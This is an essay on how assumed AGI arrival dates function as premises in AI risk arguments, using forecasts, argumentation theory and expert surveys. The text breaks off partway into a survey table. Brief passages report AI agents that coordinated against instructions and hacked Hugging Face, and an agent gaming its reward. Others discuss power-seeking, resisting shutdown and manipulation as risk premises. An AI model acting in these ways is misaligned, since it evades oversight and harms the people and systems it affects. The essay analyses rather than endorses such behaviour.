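# Taking AGI timelines as given in arguments about AI risk

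## What a timeline premise is

A timeline premise is a claim about when advanced AI will arrive, used as a step in an argument about AI risk. Examples include "Artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2035" and "It may arrive within ten years". Another is "Nothing of the kind will exist before 2060", which people use to argue that there is no need to worry yet.

Alarming arguments about AI have become common. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed an open letter that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites the letter as a sign of growing concern. The review breaks the case for catastrophe into separate claims. One of them, labelled "Timelines", is that the dangerous systems will come "in the not-too-distant future". The review weighs the evidence on misalignment and power-seeking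 but leaves timelines out of its scope. That is reasonable for a literature review, but someone who wants to conclude that governments must act this decade also needs evidence about timelines.

### AGI, HLMI, FAOL and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters usually use more exact definitions, which differ a good deal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. In 1997, Gubrud defined it as systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft that ties AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks,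 Song, Szegedy and colleagues draw on psychology in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Their standard is the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, which they split into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and measure with adapted human tests. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scores 57%.

Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines can do the whole of every occupation better than people and at lower cost. For both, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation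 is feasible, not whether it will be adopted.

Respondents expect FAOL much later than HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it, or very nearly. In the latest round, from December 2024, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a large gap in the first round too. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. Some respondents may take FAOL to require actual adoption, contrary to the question's wording. This misreading is easy to make, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

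The meaning of HLMI also varies. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and requires machines that collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Sarma and colleagues quote a third version, from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, which only requires AI to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The version in Grace and colleagues is by far the hardest to meet, so a 50% date for one version cannot be substituted for a 50% date for another.

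A hypothetical AI system called Clerk makes the differences easier to see. Clerk has no body, and a company starts selling it in 2034. In every office occupation, it outperforms nine out of ten professionals on 95% of their tasks, but it costs three times as much as a human doing the same work.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and skilled forecasters about AI, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Clerk meets this definition. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how much economic value comes from office work. It is certainly not HLMI, because it costs too much, still does some office tasks worse than people,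 and cannot wire a house. By 2038 Clerk does all office work better and more cheaply than any person, but it is still not HLMI. HLMI and FAOL come only when somebody builds good, cheap robots for it, say in 2049. The first milestone comes fifteen years before the last, so forecasters who named 2034 and 2049 could both have been right about what they were forecasting.

A definition can also be too strict in one respect and too lax in another. Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes robotics in its AGI question, so Clerk might well fail it in 2034. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the question leaves out the ability to pursue long projects.

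The word "arrive" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. The blog post *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) forecasts the "diffusion gap" separately, giving a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. For many risk arguments the earliest stage is the relevant one, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is sold.

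Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress after AGI or a similar milestone. A fast takeoff is called an "intelligence explosion", which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would come from a loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do the next round faster. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, from limited data, and say that a shortage of computing power or a few tasks that are hard to automate could still slow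 the loop.

The speed of AI progress after AGI doesn't determine when AGI arrives. It is coherent to expect AGI in 2060 followed by a six-month intelligence explosion, or AGI in 2029 followed by decades of gradual improvement. A writer whose argument needs both an early arrival and a fast takeoff has two claims to defend.

### A timeline as a set of probabilities

A timeline is a view about when AGI will arrive, and its most useful form is a probability for each period, with something left over for the possibility that AGI never comes. Here is an invented forecaster's timeline, for one fixed definition of AGI:

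| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 30% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 55% |
| 2046–2070 | 20% | 75% |
| After 2070 | 10% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | – |

If she spreads the probability evenly over the years within each dated period, her median, the year in which the running total reaches 50%, is 2043, and her middle range, from the 25% point to the 75% point, runs from 2034 to 2070. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is then 30%. No single year gets more than 4%, so even if she says "AGI in 2033", she thinks it is at least 96% likely that AGI will not arrive that year.

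The individual years she considers most likely for AGI, 2031 to 2035, come about a decade before her median. A journalist could accurately report that she sees the early 2030s as the most likely time for AGI, that her median is in the 2040s, or that she considers AGI by 2035 unlikely. An argument that uses only one of these statements leaves out most of her view.

The 15% she puts on "never" also affects her median. If someone asks her for a median *given that AGI arrives at all*, she needs the year by which half of the 85%, or 42.5%, has accumulated. That happens at the end of 2040, three years earlier than her original median, even though her opinion has not changed.

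Published forecasts often give dates that are conditional on AGI arriving at all, which is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The much-quoted median year, 2050, is conditional on this happening, as are the 25% point (2039) and the 75% point (2065). Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the institute took medians of separate answers. Still, a chance near 40% does not justify saying that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

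*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that surveys of researchers usually present their results as a cumulative curve, with a probability for each year, and that producing this curve takes several judgement calls. Grace and colleagues collect three year–probability pairs from each respondent, fit a gamma distribution to them, and average the fitted curves. A gamma distribution always climbs towards 100% eventually, so it can represent the belief that AGI will arrive extremely late, but not the belief that it may never arrive.

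A timeline can be usable without a fitted curve. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers AGI arriving after 2045 or never.

### Where the premise sits in a risk argument

The following is a simplified version of the argument that Hadshar reviews, with an illustrative date added:

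1. By 2035, developers will build AI systems capable enough to take power from humans. *(This is the timeline premise.)*
2. Some of those systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will conflict with human goals.
3. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. This power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity.

Therefore, AI systems will permanently disempower humanity.

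Premise 1 combines several claims. Hadshar lists the timeline separately from the claims that the systems will be highly capable, will pursue goals consistently over long periods, and will be aware of their own situation. An opponent might accept that very capable systems will arrive early but deny that they will have goals of their own.

Premise 1 also does not mention AGI. Hadshar draws on a 2022 report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument concerns systems that make plans, understand the strategic situation, and outperform the best humans at *some* set of powerful tasks, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Clerk might qualify in 2034, but a much narrower system might qualify years earlier. So a forecast about AGI supports premise 1 only when combined with a claim about how AGI relates to the systems that could take power, and writers seldom state that claim.

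The position of the date also matters. Carlsmith puts "By 2070" at the head of his whole list, so the catastrophe has to happen by then. In the list above, the date applies only to premise 1, and disempowerment could follow decades later, so probabilities from the two versions are for different events.

Evidence on the other premises can change while the date stays the same. In 2023, Hadshar knew of no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe a more recent incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, told to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People can dispute whether this was power-seeking in the relevant sense, but the incident bears on premises 2 and 3 far more than on the year in premise 1.

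Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The four-premise argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise, and the timeline premise is as open to dispute as any other. The reassuring argument "AGI will not arrive before 2060; preparation takes at most twenty years; so preparation can wait until 2040" is also valid, and it too is unsound if its first premise is false.

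A writer can avoid defending the date by offering a conditional argument, whose conclusion holds only on a stated supposition. An example is "*if* such systems arrive by 2035, *then* they will disempower humanity". The writer must still defend premises 2 to 4, but not the 2035 date. However, the writer cannot then assert outright that these systems will disempower humanity, because detachment, the step from "if A then B" to "B", requires support for A. The forecaster in the table could fully accept such a conditional about AGI and still give its "if" clause a probability of only 30%.

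### The present spread of views

Any particular date is hard to support because informed people disagree so widely. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Chan and colleagues, more tentatively, cite extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a conditional median of 2050. Definitions explain part of this gap, since automating AI research is not the same as outperforming professionals in every office occupation. But Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even among people who share definitions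 and information, have similar training and work in the same organisations.

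## Deciding whether a timeline may be assumed

Writers often put a date into an argument that does not need one. In the four-premise argument above, "by 2035" appears in the first premise, but the conclusion is only that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. The conclusion still follows if developers first build the dangerous systems in 2090, so the writer does not need to defend 2035 against the objection that it is too early.

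### The date-removal test

A writer can test how much a conclusion depends on a date by removing the date from the argument, then substituting a much later one, such as 2090, and checking each time whether the conclusion still follows. Any part that no longer follows depends on the date, and the writer needs to give evidence about timing only for that part.

Only deleting the date from an argument can mislead, because readers fill the gap with the date they already expect. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 will read "when AGI arrives, regulators will not be ready" and picture today's regulators. If the date is given as 2090, she has to ask why regulators would still be unready after more than sixty years. A late date also reveals the timing claims implicit in phrases such as "current techniques" or "before we are ready".

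Arguments for calm need to be tested with an earlier date instead. The argument above that preparation can wait until 2040, because AGI will not arrive before 2060, still works with 2090 in place of 2060 but fails with 2035. The same is true of any argument that superintelligence is too distant to worry about, such as the one the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published in 2016.

Without the date, the first premise reads "At some point, developers will build AI systems capable enough to take power from humans". That is much easier to defend than the version with 2035, but people can still deny it, for example because they think humanity will choose never to build such systems. To avoid this dispute too, a writer has to make the premise conditional and say "*if* developers build such systems".

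Evidence that AGI will be built at some point concerns feasibility, which is often easier to judge than timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants policymakers to prevent the development of superintelligence, makes this case in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* with the example of Wilbur Wright. In 1901 he correctly thought powered flight was possible but told his brother it was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to build the first heavier-than-air flyer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, also argues for feasibility. It points out that AI already beats the best humans at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and it finds no principled reason why progress should stop at human level.

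### Suppositions, presumptions and the burden of proof

Argumentation theorists have asked when a premise needs no defence. Douglas Walton, in *The Speech Act of Presumption* (1993), distinguishes between asserting, supposing and presuming a claim. Anyone who asserts "AGI will arrive by 2035" must give evidence when asked. Nobody can fairly demand evidence for "Suppose AGI arrives by 2035", but whatever follows from it holds only within the supposition. When a claim is presumed, both sides accept it for now, and anyone who doubts it has to show why it is wrong.

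The word "assume" can mean supposing something for the sake of argument or presuming that it is true, so a writer can shift from one to the other without noticing. For example, a paper might say "we assume AGI by 2035" on page 2 and "since AGI will arrive by 2035, governments must act now" on page 20. Readers who accepted the date as a supposition have not agreed to presume that it is true.

Writers usually assume a claim without defending it because their readers already accept it. A paper on AI policy can assume that several companies are trying to build AGI, but not the date it will arrive, because informed people's estimates are decades apart. A narrower audience may agree on more. At a workshop where everyone expects AGI before 2032, nobody will ask for a defence of that date, but the conclusions will then persuade only people who share that expectation.

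Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* sets a stricter standard than agreement. A premise is acceptable if it would be *reasonable* for the audience to accept it. It can meet this standard if it is common knowledge or if someone has given a good argument for it elsewhere, so a writer can support a timeline by citing such an argument. Govier also lets writers accept a premise provisionally, for the sake of argument, but the conclusion is then provisional too.

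James Freeman argues in *Acceptable Premises* (2005) that, roughly, there is a presumption in favour of a claim if it comes from a source that is reliable for claims of that kind, as eyesight is for the colour of a nearby car. Experts are not such a source on when AGI will arrive, at least judging by their older record. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 AI predictions made before 2015, which found that expert predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasting may have improved since then, but a writer who relies on that improvement has to show that it happened.

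The burden of proof can also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Courts demand stronger proof before they send someone to prison than before they order someone to pay a debt. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applies the same idea to AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Because the stakes are so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". This raises the standard for arguments that there is nothing to worry about, but it doesn't allow anyone to assert without evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030.

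Bengio also says that the burden shifts because there is already a compelling basic case for danger. Without that condition, anyone could shift the burden of proof just by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. One of the six AI researchers whom Hadshar interviewed described this as the best objection he or she hears from smart people. They say that the evidence is weaker than what people normally use to evaluate expensive policies, and that if they accepted it they would also have to believe many other people with strange-sounding claims. The researcher agreed that the evidence was of a weaker kind. (How far a small probability of disaster can justify action is a separate problem, which comes up again with recommendations.)

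### Four roles for a date

A date can do different work in different arguments, and the test brings this out.

| Role of the date | Example | With AGI moved to 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | If AGI has goals, it will resist being switched off | Nothing changes |
| Horizon | AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 | The claim fails, unless some other AI causes the catastrophe |
| Urgency | AGI will arrive before safeguards are ready | The claim fails, unless safeguards take more than sixty years |
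| Cause of danger | Companies racing to build AGI by 2030 will skip safety tests | The claim weakens if the companies no longer hurry |

If the date plays no role in an argument, a writer may assume any date, but it is better to leave it out, because it only gives critics something to attack. Most arguments of this kind are conditionals about what happens if someone builds AGI, but the reason given for the conditional may still depend on the date. In "If a company builds AGI, the company will lose control of it, because nobody knows how to control such a system", the reason describes what people know today, and somebody may have found out how by 2090. The example in the table relies instead on the claim that a system can't achieve its goals once it is off. People dispute that claim too, but it doesn't depend on the date.

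Some arguments for calm also don't depend on when AGI arrives. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct one that they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Even if AGI or superintelligence might emerge some day and might have goals that conflict with ours, the argument goes, humanity would first have to pass several points at which people could stop, such as building the system or giving it access to weapons. Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one", which applies equally in 2030 and 2090.

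A longer version, by Blake Richards and others, does assume a timeline. It argues that a superintelligence would need humans to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that because this is still far off, people will have many chances to reconsider. If full automation were three years away, those chances would still exist, but governments would have very little time to use them. Swoboda and colleagues raise a different objection, which doesn't depend on the timeline. They think a superintelligence could get resources without human help, for example by trading on financial markets or manipulating people, so chances to reconsider after its creation offer little protection.

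A horizon is the year by which the catastrophe in the conclusion must occur. The writer may choose any year, but may not assume that AGI will arrive by then, because the probability of catastrophe by that year depends on whether it does. Carlsmith's argument, which Hadshar sets out in an appendix, requires several things to happen before 2070. The systems he has in mind must become feasible to build, and someone must deploy them. Some of them must then seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and this must grow until it permanently disempowers all of humanity. If the systems become feasible only in 2068, everything else must happen within two years.

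Removing the deadline from a prediction, such as "catastrophe before 2070", can never make it less probable, because every catastrophe before 2070 is also a catastrophe at some point. A probability quoted without its deadline is therefore hard to compare with others. A writer can ignore the date of AGI's arrival only when estimating the probability of catastrophe *given* that AGI arrives, with no deadline on the catastrophe.

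An urgency argument compares two dates, the arrival of AGI and the completion of safeguards. The writer should not assume either date, because the argument is about which comes first. Bengio defines AGI as a system at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. He argues that nobody knows when it will emerge, and that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years or even decades to put in place. Those delays would be no reason to start now if AGI were sure to arrive in 2150.

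The forecaster from the previous section gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and a 55% chance by the end of 2045. By her forecast, a treaty that takes until the end of 2035 has a 30% chance of coming too late, and one that takes until the end of 2045 has a 55% chance. The risk changes with the treaty's date even though her views about AI stay the same, so an urgency argument needs evidence about how long treaties take as well as evidence about AGI.

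An argument that assumes a timeline also needs the right deadline. In the discussion under *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author considers a date for a measurable milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The forecaster still has to work out how that milestone relates to what matters, such as the deadline for making AI systems share human goals, which could come before or after the milestone.

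An argument for urgency often needs only a weak claim about when AGI will arrive. For example, the claim that AGI may well arrive before a treaty is ready is enough to justify starting negotiations, since starting them takes little effort. Many writers make a stronger claim than they need and then have to defend it.

Finally, an early date can itself cause danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that if the United States and China race to AGI, the race will erode safety practices and regulation. It could also start a war, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The paper defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

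Rendall and colleagues begin with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. But their argument depends more on how much the competitors hurry, and that depends on when the competitors *believe* AGI will arrive. Two governments could race dangerously towards AGI even if it were sixty years away. The paper's better evidence is therefore about governments. In 2024 a US commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. China, they say, does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

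A writer who makes this kind of argument can leave the arrival date open, but has to defend the claims that people are hurrying and that hurrying makes failure more likely. If both are right, the risk from building AGI depends on when it is built. AGI in 2029 after a frantic race would be more dangerous than AGI in 2060 after decades of careful work, so a single figure for "the risk if AGI is built" would hide a large difference.

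### How three works handle the date

Hadshar's review treats timelines as a precondition of the risk but leaves them out of its scope. An appendix briefly discusses two other preconditions, persistent goals and situational awareness, but does not address when the systems will arrive.

Most of the review passes the date-removal test. In one of its examples, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. This is evidence that AI systems can follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, whether or not dangerous systems arrive by 2035. The review's overall verdict, that the evidence is "concerning but inconclusive", doesn't depend on a date either.

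The last step of the review's argument is less secure. Hadshar concludes that our inability to confidently rule out this risk is "cause for serious concern". If the relevant systems were certain not to arrive before 2090, readers could reasonably be less concerned now, and they could learn less about those systems from the ones that existed in 2023. Hadshar says in the scope section that the review does not cover timelines, but does not repeat this in the executive summary or the conclusion. Someone who reads only those two sections will not learn that the verdict depends on an assumption about timelines that the review did not examine.

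Shah and colleagues are much more explicit. They plan for what they call Exceptional AGI, a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their "uncertain timelines assumption" is that a broad range of arrival dates is plausible, including dates before the end of this decade, though they do not say that such an early date is likely. They therefore conclude that developers need an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures that can be quickly added to the AI systems developers already build. They leave out more basic research that could take many years, although they say it might make AI safer in the end.

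The argument for urgency depends on the date here, so the date needs support. They collect forecasts to show that opinions vary widely, and they describe failed predictions to show that technology is hard to forecast. Their support for an early date is rather thin. The example they call the best is a Metaculus forecast giving an 80% chance that an AI will pass a certain Turing test by 2029. To pass, the AI has to convince at least two of three judges that it is human, in a two-hour interview with each. A system could do that without being anywhere near the 99th percentile of lawyers or engineers. A more relevant forecast in the same list is Ajeya Cotra's, from 2022, of a 15% chance by 2030 of AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. But they only claim that an early date is plausible, and 15% is enough for that.

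If AGI were certain to arrive no earlier than 2090, the case for concentrating on quick measures would largely disappear, and the slow research would be a better use of time. The paper makes clear that its choice of what to include depends heavily on the date. Shah and colleagues also make an assumption that doesn't depend on the date. They expect no large, sudden jumps in capability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, which allows them to test their methods on each new generation of systems. They deliberately make no assumption about how many months a generation takes.

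Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deliberately leave the date out of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Adler's review confirms that the book does not argue for any particular timeframe. They distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones, and they consider the outcome of building superintelligence an easy call and its date a hard one. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their example of a lottery, where nobody can say which numbers will come up but anyone can safely predict that a given ticket will lose. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's companion site, compares their position with that of Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first test was six years away.

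The title passes the date-removal test, but the full claim is narrower. As quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, it is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". By 2090 the techniques may have changed completely, and then the claim would not apply. So even though the claim never mentions a year, it is much more likely to apply if superintelligence arrives early than if it arrives late.

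Leaving out the date also doesn't make the outcome easy to predict. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that we can't calculate the odds of human extinction from AI the way we can calculate the odds of a lottery. People have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths, but none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. A defender of the book could reply that Szilard had no record of past atomic bombs either and reasoned from physics. That reply is fair, but it requires the theory of how a superintelligence would behave to be about as reliable as the physics was, which critics of the book deny.

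The book's advice to act depends on a timeline, though its claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies does not. The If Anyone Builds It site says humanity should react soon because it is unclear how much more warning there will be. It defends this by arguing that nobody can rule out an early arrival. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, and expert forecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. These examples show that forecasts can be badly wrong, but they all err by expecting progress too late. MIRI also gives an opposite example, the rare failures of self-driving cars, which have taken surprisingly long to fix.

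MIRI, the organisation behind the book's argument, would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. It admits that this is a guess and that no formal method exists for calculating the year. Showing that the guess is too early would weaken the case for reacting soon, but not the claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence.

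### When an assumed date comes to look settled

The main objection to assuming a date is that people forget it was an assumption. If fifty papers begin with "assume AGI by 2035", the next one can cite all fifty, and 2035 starts to look like a finding. The psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported a similar effect in 1977. People in their experiment rated plausible statements as more likely to be true when they had already heard them in earlier sessions.

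An explicit scope statement helps careful readers see which claims a writer is making and which the writer is only supposing. It also gives the writer something to point to when others misquote the paper. Careless readers may still mistake a supposition for a claim. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines", even though the first word of their book's title is "If". MIRI's guess of less than twenty years makes the mistake understandable, but that guess is not a claim of inevitability and isn't part of the book's argument.

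Scope statements also cannot prevent a whole field from neglecting slow research. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, complains that people working to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, and too little on plans that help if it takes longer. He offers this only as his impression, but it could easily happen even if nobody misunderstood anything. Shah and colleagues have a good reason to set slow foundational research aside in their paper. If every other group has the same good reason, nobody does that research, however clearly they all state their scope. Funders are in a better position to notice this than researchers writing individual papers.

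The objection is therefore a reason to write scope statements carefully and to keep them close to the conclusions they limit. It is not a reason to avoid assumed dates altogether, since without them nobody could examine what would happen if AGI came early, or late. Here is a scope statement for an imaginary paper about controlling AI systems:

> This paper is about whether companies could control AI systems that outperform the best human scientists, if those systems were built with 2026 training methods. It does not argue that anyone will build them, or by when. Sections 2 to 5 apply to any arrival date, as long as training methods remain similar. Section 6 recommends that governments begin inspecting AI companies now. That recommendation also depends on there being at least a 10% chance that such systems will exist by 2035, and the section includes evidence for this estimate. Readers who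 think the chance is lower can accept Sections 2 to 5 and reject the recommendation.

The statement describes the systems by what they can do, so readers don't have to guess which definition of AGI the paper uses. It mentions training methods because the argument would otherwise depend on a date without stating it. Most importantly, it specifies which conclusion needs a timeline and how strong that timeline has to be. "This paper assumes short timelines" does none of this, so a reader who disagrees about the date cannot tell how much of the paper to reject.

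The abstract also needs to include the limits set in the scope statement, because many people will read nothing else. "If companies use today's training methods to build AI that outperforms the best scientists, they will probably be unable to control it" keeps those limits, whereas "Companies will be unable to control advanced AI" drops them all.

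## Supporting the premise with expert surveys

The imaginary paper about controlling AI systems needs evidence that AI has at least a 10% chance of outperforming the best human scientists by 2035. Writers often support this kind of premise by citing a survey of AI researchers. A good survey is strong evidence of what researchers believe but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. The years it reports also depend heavily on who answered and how the surveyors worded the question.

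### The Müller and Bostrom poll

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom describe a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about the easiest version of HLMI, AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or ticked a box marked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

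Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. They came from four groups, and the largest, with 72 replies, had attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted in Oxford. These attendees probably take AGI more seriously than most people, and their median 50% year was 2040. The median was 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among members of a Greek AI association. It was also 2050 among the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. That makes 2050 the figure to quote for the opinion of leading researchers at the time, with the caveat that only 29 of them replied.

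Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly changes the year for a 50% chance, because only 7 people ticked "never" for it. But 28 people, about one in six, ticked "never" for a 90% chance. Counting their answers as later than any named year moves the median for 90% past 2075.

An earlier poll shows how much survey results depend on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 participants said when they thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". These answers probably differ from the 2013 results because the 2006 poll asked a different audience a harder question, not because the whole field changed its mind.

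The invitation to the later poll mentioned that Bostrom would also use the results in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). There he warns readers not to give such polls much weight, because the samples are small and the opinions unreliable. He concludes only that human-level AI has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that it could come much sooner or much later. That conclusion still holds if the right year is 2050 instead of 2040.

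### Four surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The most quoted surveys today are a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team writes individually to every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the surveys since 2023 have covered six conferences and journals. All four use the strict version of HLMI, which covers every task.

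| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (first published as 2059) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 remained in the analysis | 10% | 2042 |

The last row comes from Portfolio. The results of that round did not appear until September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old.

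In 2016 researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, and in the latest survey they put it 18 years away, so the predicted date has moved earlier. This counts against an old complaint, mentioned by Müller and Bostrom, that predictions of human-level AI always cluster around 25 years ahead. If researchers were only repeating a habitual number of years, the predicted date would get later with every survey.

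The HLMI date changed most, by 13 years, in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, when companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also repeated their questions about 32 specific tasks, but those dates moved by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Distant dates have more room to move than near ones, but the contrast suggests that the HLMI date is less firmly tied to evidence about particular abilities than it should be.

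Other answers from 2023 are also inconsistent with each other. The 50% date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2050. The 50% date for HLMI was 2047, even though HLMI has to be able to do every task, including this one. Partly different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent, but a single careful forecaster would not believe the combined forecast.

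A response rate of 10% or 15% is normal for a survey sent to about 20,000 people. A low response rate distorts the results only if those who answer think differently from those who don't. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts pays respondents and tells them only that the survey is about the future of AI progress. It also compared people who answered in 2023 with people who did not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average, and those who did answer expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so the published date may be slightly too late.

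Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals used to choose whom to survey. If these researchers expect faster progress than university researchers do, as the heads of their companies do, this also makes the published AGI forecast too late.

The main weakness of these surveys is that AI researchers know how AI works but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no unusual skill at forecasting as far as anyone knows. A larger sample would not fix this. AI Impacts wants people to treat the answers as rough estimates. It defends collecting them by saying that governments already rely on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it, and that informed guesses are better than unstated ones. This is a good reason to listen to researchers, but not to trust an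 estimate of 2042 over one of 2052.

### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues asked about full automation in several ways. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which is about tasks, and others for FAOL, which is about occupations. Within each group, half received probabilities and had to supply years, and the other half received years and had to supply probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

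| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
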